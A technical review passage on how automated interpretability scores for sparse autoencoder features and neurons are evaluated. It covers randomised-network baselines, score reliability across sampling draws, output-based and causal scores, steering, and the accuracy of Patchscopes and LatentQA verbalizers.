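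Some published comparisons rely heavily on these tests, including EleutherAI's comparison of human and machine-written labels. In the later paper, Llama 70B's labels had medians of 0.76 in fuzzing and 0.74 in detection, compared with 0.75 and 0.74 for the human labels. In simulation, the human labels scored 0.36 and Llama's 0.29. The human sample covered only 100 features, and simulation has its own faults, but the apparent tie in fuzzing and detection may partly reflect how easy these yes-or-no tests are. Neither would be likely to distinguish the label "stop" from "stop after don't or won't".

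## Average scores as a way to compare sparse autoencoders

Researchers who compare sparse autoencoders usually score a sample of features from each one and take the average. They treat the autoencoder with the higher average as the more interpretable. Averaging largely cancels out the errors in single scores if those errors are independent. It doesn't remove errors that affect all features alike, and it can't show whether a well-explained feature reflects anything the target model has learned.

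### Claims that rest on an average

The best-known claim based on average scores is that autoencoder features are more interpretable than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues supported it with average simulation scores, and EleutherAI's researchers later ran their own tests, on which features also scored higher than neurons. Human raters also preferred features by a wide margin.

Differences between designs of autoencoder are usually much smaller. Van der Ben and colleagues compared three dictionaries that the makers of SAEBench had trained on the small language model Pythia-160M. One has the standard design, which penalises the total strength of the features. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations in each batch of text. Matryoshka trains a series of nested dictionaries, each larger than the last. The average scores were:

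| Design | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.756 | 0.658 | 0.545 | 0.633 |
| BatchTopK | 0.682 | 0.657 | 0.554 | 0.613 |
| Matryoshka | 0.602 | 0.678 | 0.546 | 0.622 |

Each of the four scores ranks the designs in a different order. Matryoshka comes last in simulation and first in detection. On the larger model, Apertus-8B, it comes first in simulation, so the order also depends on the target model.

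*ScopeSAE* (2026) ranks methods by their average score over 100 features. For each feature, GPT-4o sees the strongest examples and returns a description and a score in the same answer. Like human ratings of top examples, this score can't show that a description is too broad.

A sample of 100 features also limits precision. If scores vary between features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error is about 0.03 for one average and 0.04 for the difference between two averages. The second margin is twice the largest difference between detection scores in the table.

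### Random weights, similar scores

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the randomised-network test on average scores. They used five models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Random, new embeddings:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the original. This includes the embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token at the model's input.
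- **Random, trained embeddings:** the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings.
- **Step 0:** the weights that the model had before its training began.
- **Control:** the trained model, but with a fresh random vector at the input every time a token occurs, so that "dog" never looks the same twice.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing, with 100 features per autoencoder. The score is the chance that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

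For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap, while the control stays near chance. Heap and colleagues plot these averages without giving the numbers, but they list the scores of 16 sampled features per version, two from each of eight layers. The table gives the averages of those scores. It also shows the entropy of the tokens on which the features fire, which is 0 if a feature's strongest examples all involve the same token and rises as they involve a wider variety of tokens.

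| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, new embeddings | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Sixteen features are too few to rank the first four versions, but the control is clearly different.

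Chen later found that in EleutherAI's delphi software, which Heap and colleagues used for fuzzing, the position and number of marks can reveal the answer. If Llama had relied on these cues, it should have scored well on the control too. Detection, which has no marks, also gave similar results for trained and random models.

The overlap has exceptions. Random versions of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as models got larger. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because its concepts are rare in the same way its words are, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

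They also cite Bricken and colleagues as finding that automatic scores distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one, although the random model did better on one of those scores.

The same experiments show that a poor autoencoder can also get a high average score. For Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained some autoencoders with very small dictionaries and only four active features per token. These reconstructed the activations clearly worse than the normal ones, but their explanation scores were similar. Severe undertraining did lower scores, which fell sharply in the later layers when autoencoders were trained on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion.

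### Faithful to the feature, uninformative about the model

One feature from layer 24 of a Pythia-6.9B model with entirely random weights fires on the word "vegetables". Its label names that word and scores 0.960. Another feature, from layer 28 of the version with trained embeddings, has a label about the ampersand that gets a perfect score of 1.000. Both labels seem to be right, so it would be a mistake to score them lower.

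Such features exist because a random network still carries information about its input. The token "vegetables" always enters the model as the same vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector without erasing it. The activation in layer 24 therefore depends strongly on the input token, and an autoencoder can find a direction for that token. The control removes this information by changing the token's vector each time it appears, and the scores fall to chance.

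Heap and colleagues explain with a simple model why random weights need not destroy such structure. Suppose that an activation vector is x = Dz, where z is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are the features' directions. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The list z is unchanged, so the same few features are active but have new directions. Real layers are not purely linear, but in small experiments a random two-layer network preserved this structure and may have strengthened it. After word vectors had passed through such a network, autoencoders could rebuild them using fewer or weaker features than before. The same was true of random noise, so some of the apparent structure may come from the network itself. Heap and colleagues leave open whether structure preserved from the input or structure added by the network matters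 more in the Pythia models.

The high score for the "vegetables" label is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. Better test passages wouldn't show that either. One would have to compare the trained model with a random one, or measure something else about the features, such as the entropy in the table. Entropy rises in the later layers of the trained model, as one would expect if features there respond to ideas that can be put in many different words, but it stays low in the random versions.

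Other scores in the same collection look wrong. A feature from layer 16 of the fully random model is labelled "Polite expressions of gratitude" and scores 0.946, but in all five printed passages it fires on the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "découvrir". It may also fire on thanks in passages that aren't printed; otherwise, a label that has nothing to do with the feature got a high score. Similarly, a feature of the trained model is labelled as words starting with "Re" and scores 0.961, although its passages contain names such as "Kreep", "Kreber" and "Kregen". Avoiding errors like these would take a better test of the label.

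A more interesting feature can also lower the average. In layer 28 of the trained model, one feature fires in five passages that all mention the company Procter & Gamble. Its label describes short fragments of words, and it scores 0.713, far below the random model's ampersand feature. Across the whole sample from the random models, features that fire on more varied tokens tend to get lower scores. Some features in the trained model fire on varied tokens and still score high, but an average doesn't show how many. A dictionary of single-word features could therefore have a higher average than one with more abstract features.

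Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. An earlier version of the paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and the new title identifies the metrics as the problem. They also accept that a random network performs a basic kind of computation, which an autoencoder might describe faithfully.

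### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

A different control keeps the trained model and randomises the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with Gemma 2 2B. They trained three versions that restrict either the encoder, the layer that determines when each feature fires, or the decoder, the layer that holds the features' directions:

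- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so that only the threshold for firing and the decoder can learn.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each version, and the labels were tested by detection, using 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't. With the BatchTopK design, the fully trained autoencoder averaged 0.90 and the one with a soft-frozen decoder averaged 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned a meaningful set of features. The soft-frozen version also came close to the fully trained one on two tests that don't involve labels, one on finding a feature for a given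 concept and the other on editing facts.

The comparison is weaker evidence against explanation scores than it seems. Detection tests when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and the encoder was trained without restriction in the soft-frozen version. The directions weren't close to random either. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction whose similarity to its starting point may fall to 0.8 can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction that was initially unrelated to it.

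The frozen encoder is the better control for a score based on when features fire, and it did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. Detection scores therefore do fall when the firing pattern is random, although 30% is still a lot for features whose encoder learned only a threshold. Korznikov and colleagues ran the scoring only once per version, so small differences such as 0.88 against 0.90 mean little.

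Explanation scores also agree somewhat with feature stability, a measure that doesn't use labels. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the random starting weights. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. Stable features had higher detection scores than unstable ones, and 4.5 times as many of them had a perfect score.

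The stable features were also more useful. Removing some of them damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. So in a trained model, a low detection score may indicate that a feature is a minor product of one training run. But these results are averages over large groups, so they don't show that any particular high-scoring feature matters.

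### How far the settings move the score

Even a score that measures the right thing is of little use for comparing papers if it depends heavily on how each paper set up the test. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the set-up one part at a time for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, aiming for about 250 features from each of their two models. They used four collections of text (the Pile, C4, Wikipedia and computer code), two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini) and three rewordings of each label. They also drew ten passages at random from each feature's 100 strongest, five times over. For Pythia-160M, the averages had these ranges:

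| What changed | Average simulation score | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Design of autoencoder | 0.60 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.68 |
| Collection of text | 0.57 to 0.71 | 0.66 to 0.69 |
| Random draw of passages | −0.12 to 0.52 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Explainer | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Wording of the label | 0.63 to 0.67 | 0.66 to 0.67 |

They then estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the share from the random draw is 59% in the main text and 50% in the full table in the appendix. The share from the design is less than 7% in the main text and 2% in the table. In both versions, the pipeline choices together account for more of the variance than the design does, and the same is true for all four scores on both models. The design had its largest share for detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounts for 15% of the variance in the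 table. BatchTopK averaged 0.70 there and the other two designs 0.62.

These shares probably understate how much the design matters when comparing averages. In the simulation column, changing the design moved the average slightly more than changing the text did, yet the table attributes 38% of the variance to the text and 2% to the design. Much of the 38% must therefore come from individual features whose scores rise on one collection of text and fall on another, and these changes mostly cancel out in an average. The design's share can't include such feature-by-feature changes, because features in different autoencoders can't be matched one to one.

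### Stable averages, unstable features

The measure of consistency that van der Ben and colleagues use, the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between features, is called the intraclass correlation:

intraclass correlation = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The result is 1 if each feature gets the same score in every run and scores differ between features. It is about 0 if a feature's score in one run doesn't help predict its score in the next. Estimates can also be slightly negative.

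Suppose three features score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in one run and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 in the next. The average is 0.5 both times, so it would look stable to someone comparing autoencoders. But the highest-scoring feature in the first run scores lowest in the second, so someone using the scores to choose a feature to study would pick a different one each time.

Detection comes close to this. Its average on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, but its intraclass correlation was only 0.18 there and 0.07 on Apertus-8B. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with those on another about as much as expected by chance on Apertus-8B, and perhaps twice as much on Pythia-160M. Changing the explainer had less effect, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.85, and rewording the labels had the least, with 0.82 and 0.93.

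Simulation has a different problem, because its averages weren't stable either:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

Each average covers more than 150 features, so independent random draws should move it by only a few hundredths. Here it moves by more than 0.6, and in almost the same way for two unrelated models, so something about each draw must have affected most of the features together. For example, the software may have picked passages at the same ranks for every feature, though van der Ben and colleagues don't discuss this.

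In the most striking example, one feature got nearly the same label on all five draws, about algebraic equations and variables, while its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The lowest score came on the fifth draw, which also had the lowest average. Part of the 59% may therefore be peculiar to this set-up. But a shared shift wouldn't change the order of the features, so it can't explain the unstable rankings.

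### What a fair comparison can repair

A shift in scores that affects all features alike cancels out when a researcher scores both autoencoders on the same draws, with the same text, explainer and scorer, but not when a reader compares averages from two papers. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the text, the way they sampled passages, the number of draws and the explainer. They also propose repeating the evaluation on several draws before interpreting a difference. They advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the lists of top features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts.

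Some of the variation between collections of text reflects real differences and shouldn't be removed. One feature of Pythia-160M was labeled as being about bacteria and infection on the Pile and about computer viruses on code, with simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. Both labels may be right for their own kind of text. A feature that fires only on code should also score differently on Wikipedia. This explanation is less convincing for the Pile and C4. Van der Ben and colleagues treat them as similar collections of general web text, yet the scores of individual features were inconsistent between them too.

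Their conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable in every condition may not apply elsewhere. Their average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, barely above chance, so there was little variation between features to detect. EleutherAI's fuzzing scores had a median of about 0.76. Their experiments also used a single scorer and one layer per model.

Randomised baselines address a separate problem, which is how to interpret a high average. Heap and colleagues recommend them as a routine check, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a new design should clearly beat their restricted autoencoders. The useful number is then the margin over the baseline, scored under the same settings. Repeating the test on more draws can't replace this comparison, because the ampersand feature from the random network might well score 1.000 on every draw. Van der Ben and colleagues measured only whether the scores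 are consistent (reliability), not whether they measure interpretability (validity).

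## Scores for what a feature does to the model's output

Nearly all the scores described so far test when a unit fires. A label can pass all those tests without explaining how the unit affects the model's output. To find out whether OpenAI's full-stop neuron prepares a capital letter or counts sentences, a researcher has to change its activation and watch the output. If it prepares a capital letter, silencing it should make a capitalised next word less likely. If it counts sentences, silencing it may leave the next word unchanged and affect only tasks that depend on the count.

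### Swapping values between two sentences

Huang and colleagues, whose audit of OpenAI's GPT-2 labels found low precision and recall, also tested whether the labelled neurons affect GPT-2 XL's output. They recorded a neuron's activation at one position in a source sentence, then wrote that value into the same position while the model processed another sentence. If the neuron carries the year, this swap should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. They used only tasks that the model always gets right, so a failed swap can't be due to the model's own mistakes.

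The success rate is the share of sentence pairs for which the swap produces the source sentence's answer. The year task is only an illustration. Huang and colleagues measured success rates for six concepts, including numbers, places and people's names, which cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels. Each concept had two tasks, and each task had 256 sentence pairs. One task was to name a country's capital, and another was to choose "she" after "Alice didn't come because".

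Many neurons have similar labels, so the researchers swapped whole groups of them, from 1% to 100% of the neurons under study. They chose each group by GPT-4's labels and scores, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the concept in the test sentences.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Those chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. Huang and colleagues plot the success rates without printing the values. They do report that in the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept (1,280 neurons) accounted for 80% of the causal effect. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as expected.

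Activation tracking did well, so a neuron's firing in GPT-2 is related to its effect on the output, but the labels failed to identify the neurons that mattered. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the labels, because the tracking method chose its neurons using the test sentences themselves. The groups are also a poor test of the labels for rare concepts. Only 0.1% of all labels concern plural endings, so even a group of 1% of the neurons probably consisted mostly of neurons labelled as something else.

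A failed swap is also evidence against an explanation only for the task tested. As Huang and colleagues point out, a neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect numbers if it is in an early layer, or compare them if it is in a later one.

### Labels written from the output

If labels written from activating text miss a feature's effect on the model's output, one remedy is to write them from that effect. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, the activating text and the output suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would reveal alone.

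They tested two ways of producing such labels. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Finding these tokens takes one matrix multiplication and no input text. The other method, token change, runs the model on 32 short passages with and without the feature fixed at a high value, and gives GPT-4o mini the tokens whose scores changed most.

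Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every label in two ways. For the input-based test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature if the label was right, and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output-based test, the researchers amplified or suppressed the feature while the target model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features. GPT-4o mini then read the label and the three sets of text and chose the set it thought matched the label, so random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

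The table shows the percentage of SAE feature labels that passed. The features come from the MLP layers (which contain the neurons) of two models. The margins of error are about 3 points.

| How the label was made | Llama 3.1 8B, input | Llama 3.1 8B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest activating examples | 56.4 | 49.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
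| Token change | 25.4 | 53.1 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| One label from all three kinds of data | 62.7 | 51.6 | 50.2 | 37.1 |
| The three labels joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 24.4 | 37.2 |

Labels written from activating examples scored clearly higher than output-based labels on the input-based test. Output-based labels can score far below 50% on it because a feature that doesn't activate on any of the ten sentences counts as a failure. On the output-based test, labels written from examples lost their advantage, and token change scored slightly higher. The advantage of output-based labels was larger for features of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. For these features, 56.5% of the projection labels passed, compared with 49.2% of those written from examples. For the same kind of feature in GPT-2, the three methods scored within 1.3 percentage points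 of each other.

Combining the sources improved scores on both tests, by 6% to 10% over the best single method for Gemma. But the labels in the last two rows of the table use the same information and their scores differ by 24 to 26 points on the input test, so the form of a label strongly affects its score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that a detailed label makes it easier to write a sentence containing an activating word, while a concise one is easier to match to generated text. Some of the gain from combining may come from the labels' wording.

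They also compared example-based and projection labels by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the projection label was a more general version of the example-based label or described a different aspect of the feature. Disagreement is probably more common among features whose labels failed a test.

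Output-based labels can help find inputs that activate features that seem never to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features and built test prompts from their labels and promoted tokens. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In most cases, though, the prompt was a single token after the marker that begins a text, and activation on such a prompt doesn't show that the feature fires in ordinary writing.

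### Two ways to put a number on the effect

The output-based test gives only a pass or a fail. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which introduced detection and fuzzing, also proposed a graded intervention score. The target model, Gemma 2 9B, continues a passage by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each continuation and assigns a probability to the label as a description of what the text contains an unusual amount of. The score is

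average of [ ln p(label | amplified text) − ln p(label | normal text) ]

If the label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the normal text and 1 in 100 after the amplified text, that passage contributes ln 10, or about 2.3. Subtracting the label's log probability after the normal text removes the advantage of labels to which the scorer assigns a high probability anyway.

A very strong intervention would make almost any feature easy to label, because the model would produce the same words every time. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength for each feature until the model's next-token probabilities had shifted by a set amount. They calculated the shift using KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

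Intervention scores passed two controls, with features of a trained autoencoder scoring higher than those of a random one and real labels scoring higher than shuffled ones. In layer 32, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. One feature in that layer made the model write words about reputation but had a detection score of only 0.6, because no simple description fitted the text on which it fired. A low detection or fuzzing score may therefore mean that a feature is easier to describe by its effect than by the text on which it fires. But the correlation can't show that a label that accurately describes when a feature fires will describe its effect badly, because each feature had a separate label for each test.

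Puri and colleagues do score the same label on both sides. Their FADE framework has three measures of how well a label fits the activations and one, which they call faithfulness, for the effect on the output. The target model continues random passages while the researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors, and a language model judges how often the labelled concept appears. If R₀ is the share of continuations containing the concept when the unit is set to zero, and R is the highest share at any factor, then

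faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

with negative values set to zero. For example, a concept that appears in 2% of the texts at zero and 19% at the best factor gives a score of 0.17. That was the average for SAE features of Gemma 2 2B. For the model's neurons it was about 0.01.

The gap between features and neurons may be partly due to the method. For SAE features, the factors multiply the highest activation in the data, but for neurons they multiply the neuron's activation on the random passage. If that activation is close to zero, multiplying it changes little.

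Comparisons between labels of the same features don't have this problem, and they suggest that improving a label's fit to the activations does little for its fit to the output. When Puri and colleagues gave the explainer 20 worked examples instead of none, clarity, which measures how well sentences written from the label activate the feature, rose from 0.53 to 0.61, while faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Labels from vocabulary projection had the highest faithfulness, 0.29, compared with 0.21 for labels from activating examples, but their clarity was only 0.38, compared with 0.57.

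### Choosing a feature to steer with

The difference matters most for steering, which means amplifying a feature so that the model writes more about a concept. Someone who wants text about hair might search a feature dictionary for "hair" and amplify the features that turn up. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows how this can go wrong.

Two scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. The output score measures how much more likely the model is to produce the highest-ranked of those tokens after the prompt "In my experience," when the feature is amplified.

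One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was practically zero. Amplifying it moderately did not produce the word, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature's effect therefore differed from what its label would lead a user to expect. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Few features scored high on both measures. Features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores.

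Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. A language model rates each text from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for the presence of the concept, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
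| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing against AxBench's figures. Compared with their own rerun, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered average also covers only the features that remain. Filtering doesn't help a user who wants a concept whose feature was removed, except that they now know not to rely on that feature.

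Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether autoencoders with better labels are better for steering on average. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models and compared detection scores with AxBench scores. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.298, so the two scores put about 65% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for autoencoders with about 50 active features per token and absent for those with several hundred.

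Choosing features by their effect helped much more. Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 using Arad and colleagues' output score. Part of that rise may come from hindsight, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features on the steering task and kept the best one for each autoencoder.

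They also conclude that interpretability no longer matters once the best steering features have been selected, citing a correlation of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection. The percentage gain is different from the final steering score, and an autoencoder that starts with a low score has more room to gain, so the correlation can't support such a strong conclusion.

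The same problem arises when researchers choose features by their activations, without a label. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features whose activations best correlate with a behaviour is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. Even when a feature does steer the output, the effect can differ from what its label describes. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), amplifying a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" produced text about other sports.

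*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that successful steering along a direction identifies a way to control the model. Showing that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept also requires evidence from how the model computes without steering.

### Idle units, broken text and suggestible judges

A causal score near zero doesn't prove that a unit has no role. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 point to the model's score for "Ottawa", which leads the next candidate by 5 points. Silencing any one of them leaves a lead of 4, so the answer stays the same and each neuron appears to have no role, but silencing six changes the answer. Huang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since single swaps did nothing and swaps of whole layers worked.

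*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, favours amplifying a feature over switching it off, because amplification can reveal an effect even when other features carry the same behaviour. But amplification also pushes the model outside its normal range, and the usual strength, based on the feature's peak activation, is only a convention. The results can be very sensitive to the strength chosen. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, amplifying a feature for the effects of coffee on health worked as intended at a factor of 5, gave unexpected results at 6 and broke the output at 8.

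A cautious limit on strength creates the opposite problem. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 2.7% of the features in layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model and 46% of those in layer 36 did not respond within the tested range. A score with a fixed upper limit on strength would have counted all of these features as having no effect.

Adjusting each feature to the same KL divergence makes features easier to compare, but doesn't guarantee normal text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubled their usual limits for 800 features, the text degenerated more often, in one case into long strings of "purchase", yet the scores were similar. A judge looking for the word "purchase" will accept such a string. Puri and colleagues don't check whether the altered text makes sense either, but AxBench does, with its fluency rating. The swap is safer in this respect because each neuron takes a value it had on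 another sentence, although swapping hundreds at once may create a combination that never occurs naturally.

The judge is another source of error, because it knows what to look for. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tell theirs to search for the words and themes in the label and to expect noisy text. To guard against this error, they include two random features for comparison, since a judge that found the concept everywhere could not tell the real feature from the random ones. They also compared the judge with three graduate students on 100 features, and the result supported using a model as the judge. However, when six students rated the labels directly, projection labels did somewhat worse on output than the automatic test had suggested. The researchers think people may struggle to notice subtle changes across many texts.

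FADE doesn't give the judge a rival text to compare against, so its scores depend more on the judge's standards. Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini, their usual judge, with the larger GPT-4o on ordinary passages. GPT-4o mini agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the concept, but on only 45% of those that GPT-4o rated as partly related. FADE's measure also counts only increases in the concept, so a neuron that suppresses a concept can score zero even if its label is accurate.

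Shuffling the labels shows how much of a score comes from a generous judge, but it can't explain a score of zero. That requires a case with a known answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), which tests a way of estimating each feature's contribution to a prediction, deletes the only emotional word from each test sentence. The sentiment should then shift in a known direction. If the model's output doesn't shift that way, a near-zero score for a feature on that task may reflect an insensitive test. The researchers check this before drawing any conclusion about the feature.

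## Question-answering accuracy for Patchscopes and LatentQA

A label for a neuron or feature has to hold across many texts, while a verbalizer answers a question about the activations from one text, such as which currency the country in that text uses. Researchers usually score a verbalizer by the share of its answers that are correct. That share includes any correct answers it works out from its own knowledge, as in the example of the farmers and their hedge.

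### How the two methods work

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, have a language model interpret its own activations without any extra training. To find out whether its activation for "United States" gives access to the country's largest city, they proceed as follows:

1. The model reads a passage that mentions the United States, and the researchers save the activation of "States" at one layer.
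2. The model starts to process a second prompt, "The largest city in x".
3. At some layer, the researchers replace the activation of "x" with the saved one.
4. The model continues the text, and the researchers check whether the continuation contains "New York City".

The second run doesn't include the original passage, so the answer must come from the saved activation, the model's weights, or both. Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the swap can add information, so they claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of those layers, not that the activation stores all of it.

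One example in the Patchscopes paper takes activations for the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" from the model Vicuna 13B and inserts them into a second run. With the activation from layer 1 or 2, the second run described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 4 it described a royal title, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself, including her humanitarian work. The layer at which the parts of the name are combined is a fact about the target model, but the detail about humanitarian work may have come from the second run.

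Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) train the verbalizer in *LatentQA*, starting from a copy of the target model. They put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before a question about the colour of the sky and record the target model's activations at layer 15. Another language model writes questions and answers about the expected behaviour, for example that the assistant will speak like a pirate. The researchers then insert the activations at the verbalizer's first layer and train it to give those answers. The full training set has 16,732 examples.

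In early experiments, the verbalizer often failed to generalise. Pan and colleagues suspected that it could take a shortcut by reading the word "pirate" directly from the activations of the instruction. For some examples, they therefore supplied only the activations of the ordinary question, which still carry traces of the instruction because the model attends to earlier tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that training the verbalizer addresses a weakness of Patchscopes, in which a model without this training receives activations unlike those it normally processes at that point.

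### One attempt or 32

Both papers test their methods on facts about a subject, such as an athlete's sport or a product's maker. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in its first 20 tokens. Patchscopes requires choosing a layer at which to insert the saved activation. The researchers try every layer and count the question as correct if any attempt succeeds. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each saved activation gets 32 attempts.

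As an illustration, suppose that there are ten possible sports and each attempt is an independent random guess. The chance that at least one of the 32 is right is

1 − (9/10)³² ≈ 0.97

Real attempts gain less from the rule than this, because inserting the same activation into neighbouring layers probably often produces similar text, and some attempts won't name a sport at all. But the rule still makes a large difference. In Li and colleagues' tests on six kinds of question, Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 with a single insertion, from layer 15 into the first layer, and 0.38 with all insertion layers allowed. Part of that gap may arise because the first layer is a poor place to insert an activation.

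The rule also affects what Ghandeharioun and colleagues concluded from comparing Patchscopes with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations. On the model GPT-J, Patchscopes was significantly more accurate on six of 12 tasks. For example, it named a company's chief executive 48% of the time, compared with 5% for the probe. But the probe made only one prediction per question and could choose only among answers in its training data. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples.

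In another experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes with Vicuna 13B on 46 questions that require two steps, such as naming the head of the company that created Visual Basic. Patchscopes got 50% right, and the same model prompted to think step by step got 36%. However, Patchscopes was counted as correct on a question if any pair of source and insertion layers worked. The model has 40 layers, which allows up to 1,600 pairs, while the prompted model had one attempt. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, not as a competitor to step-by-step prompting.

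LatentQA's verbalizer gives only one answer, so it doesn't benefit from the rule. Pan and colleagues report an average accuracy of 70% on six tasks, 38 percentage points above Patchscopes and 32 above linear probes. Their verbalizer read activations from Llama 3 8B, but they copied the probe results from the Patchscopes paper, which used GPT-J. The 32-point gap therefore partly reflects the difference between the two models.

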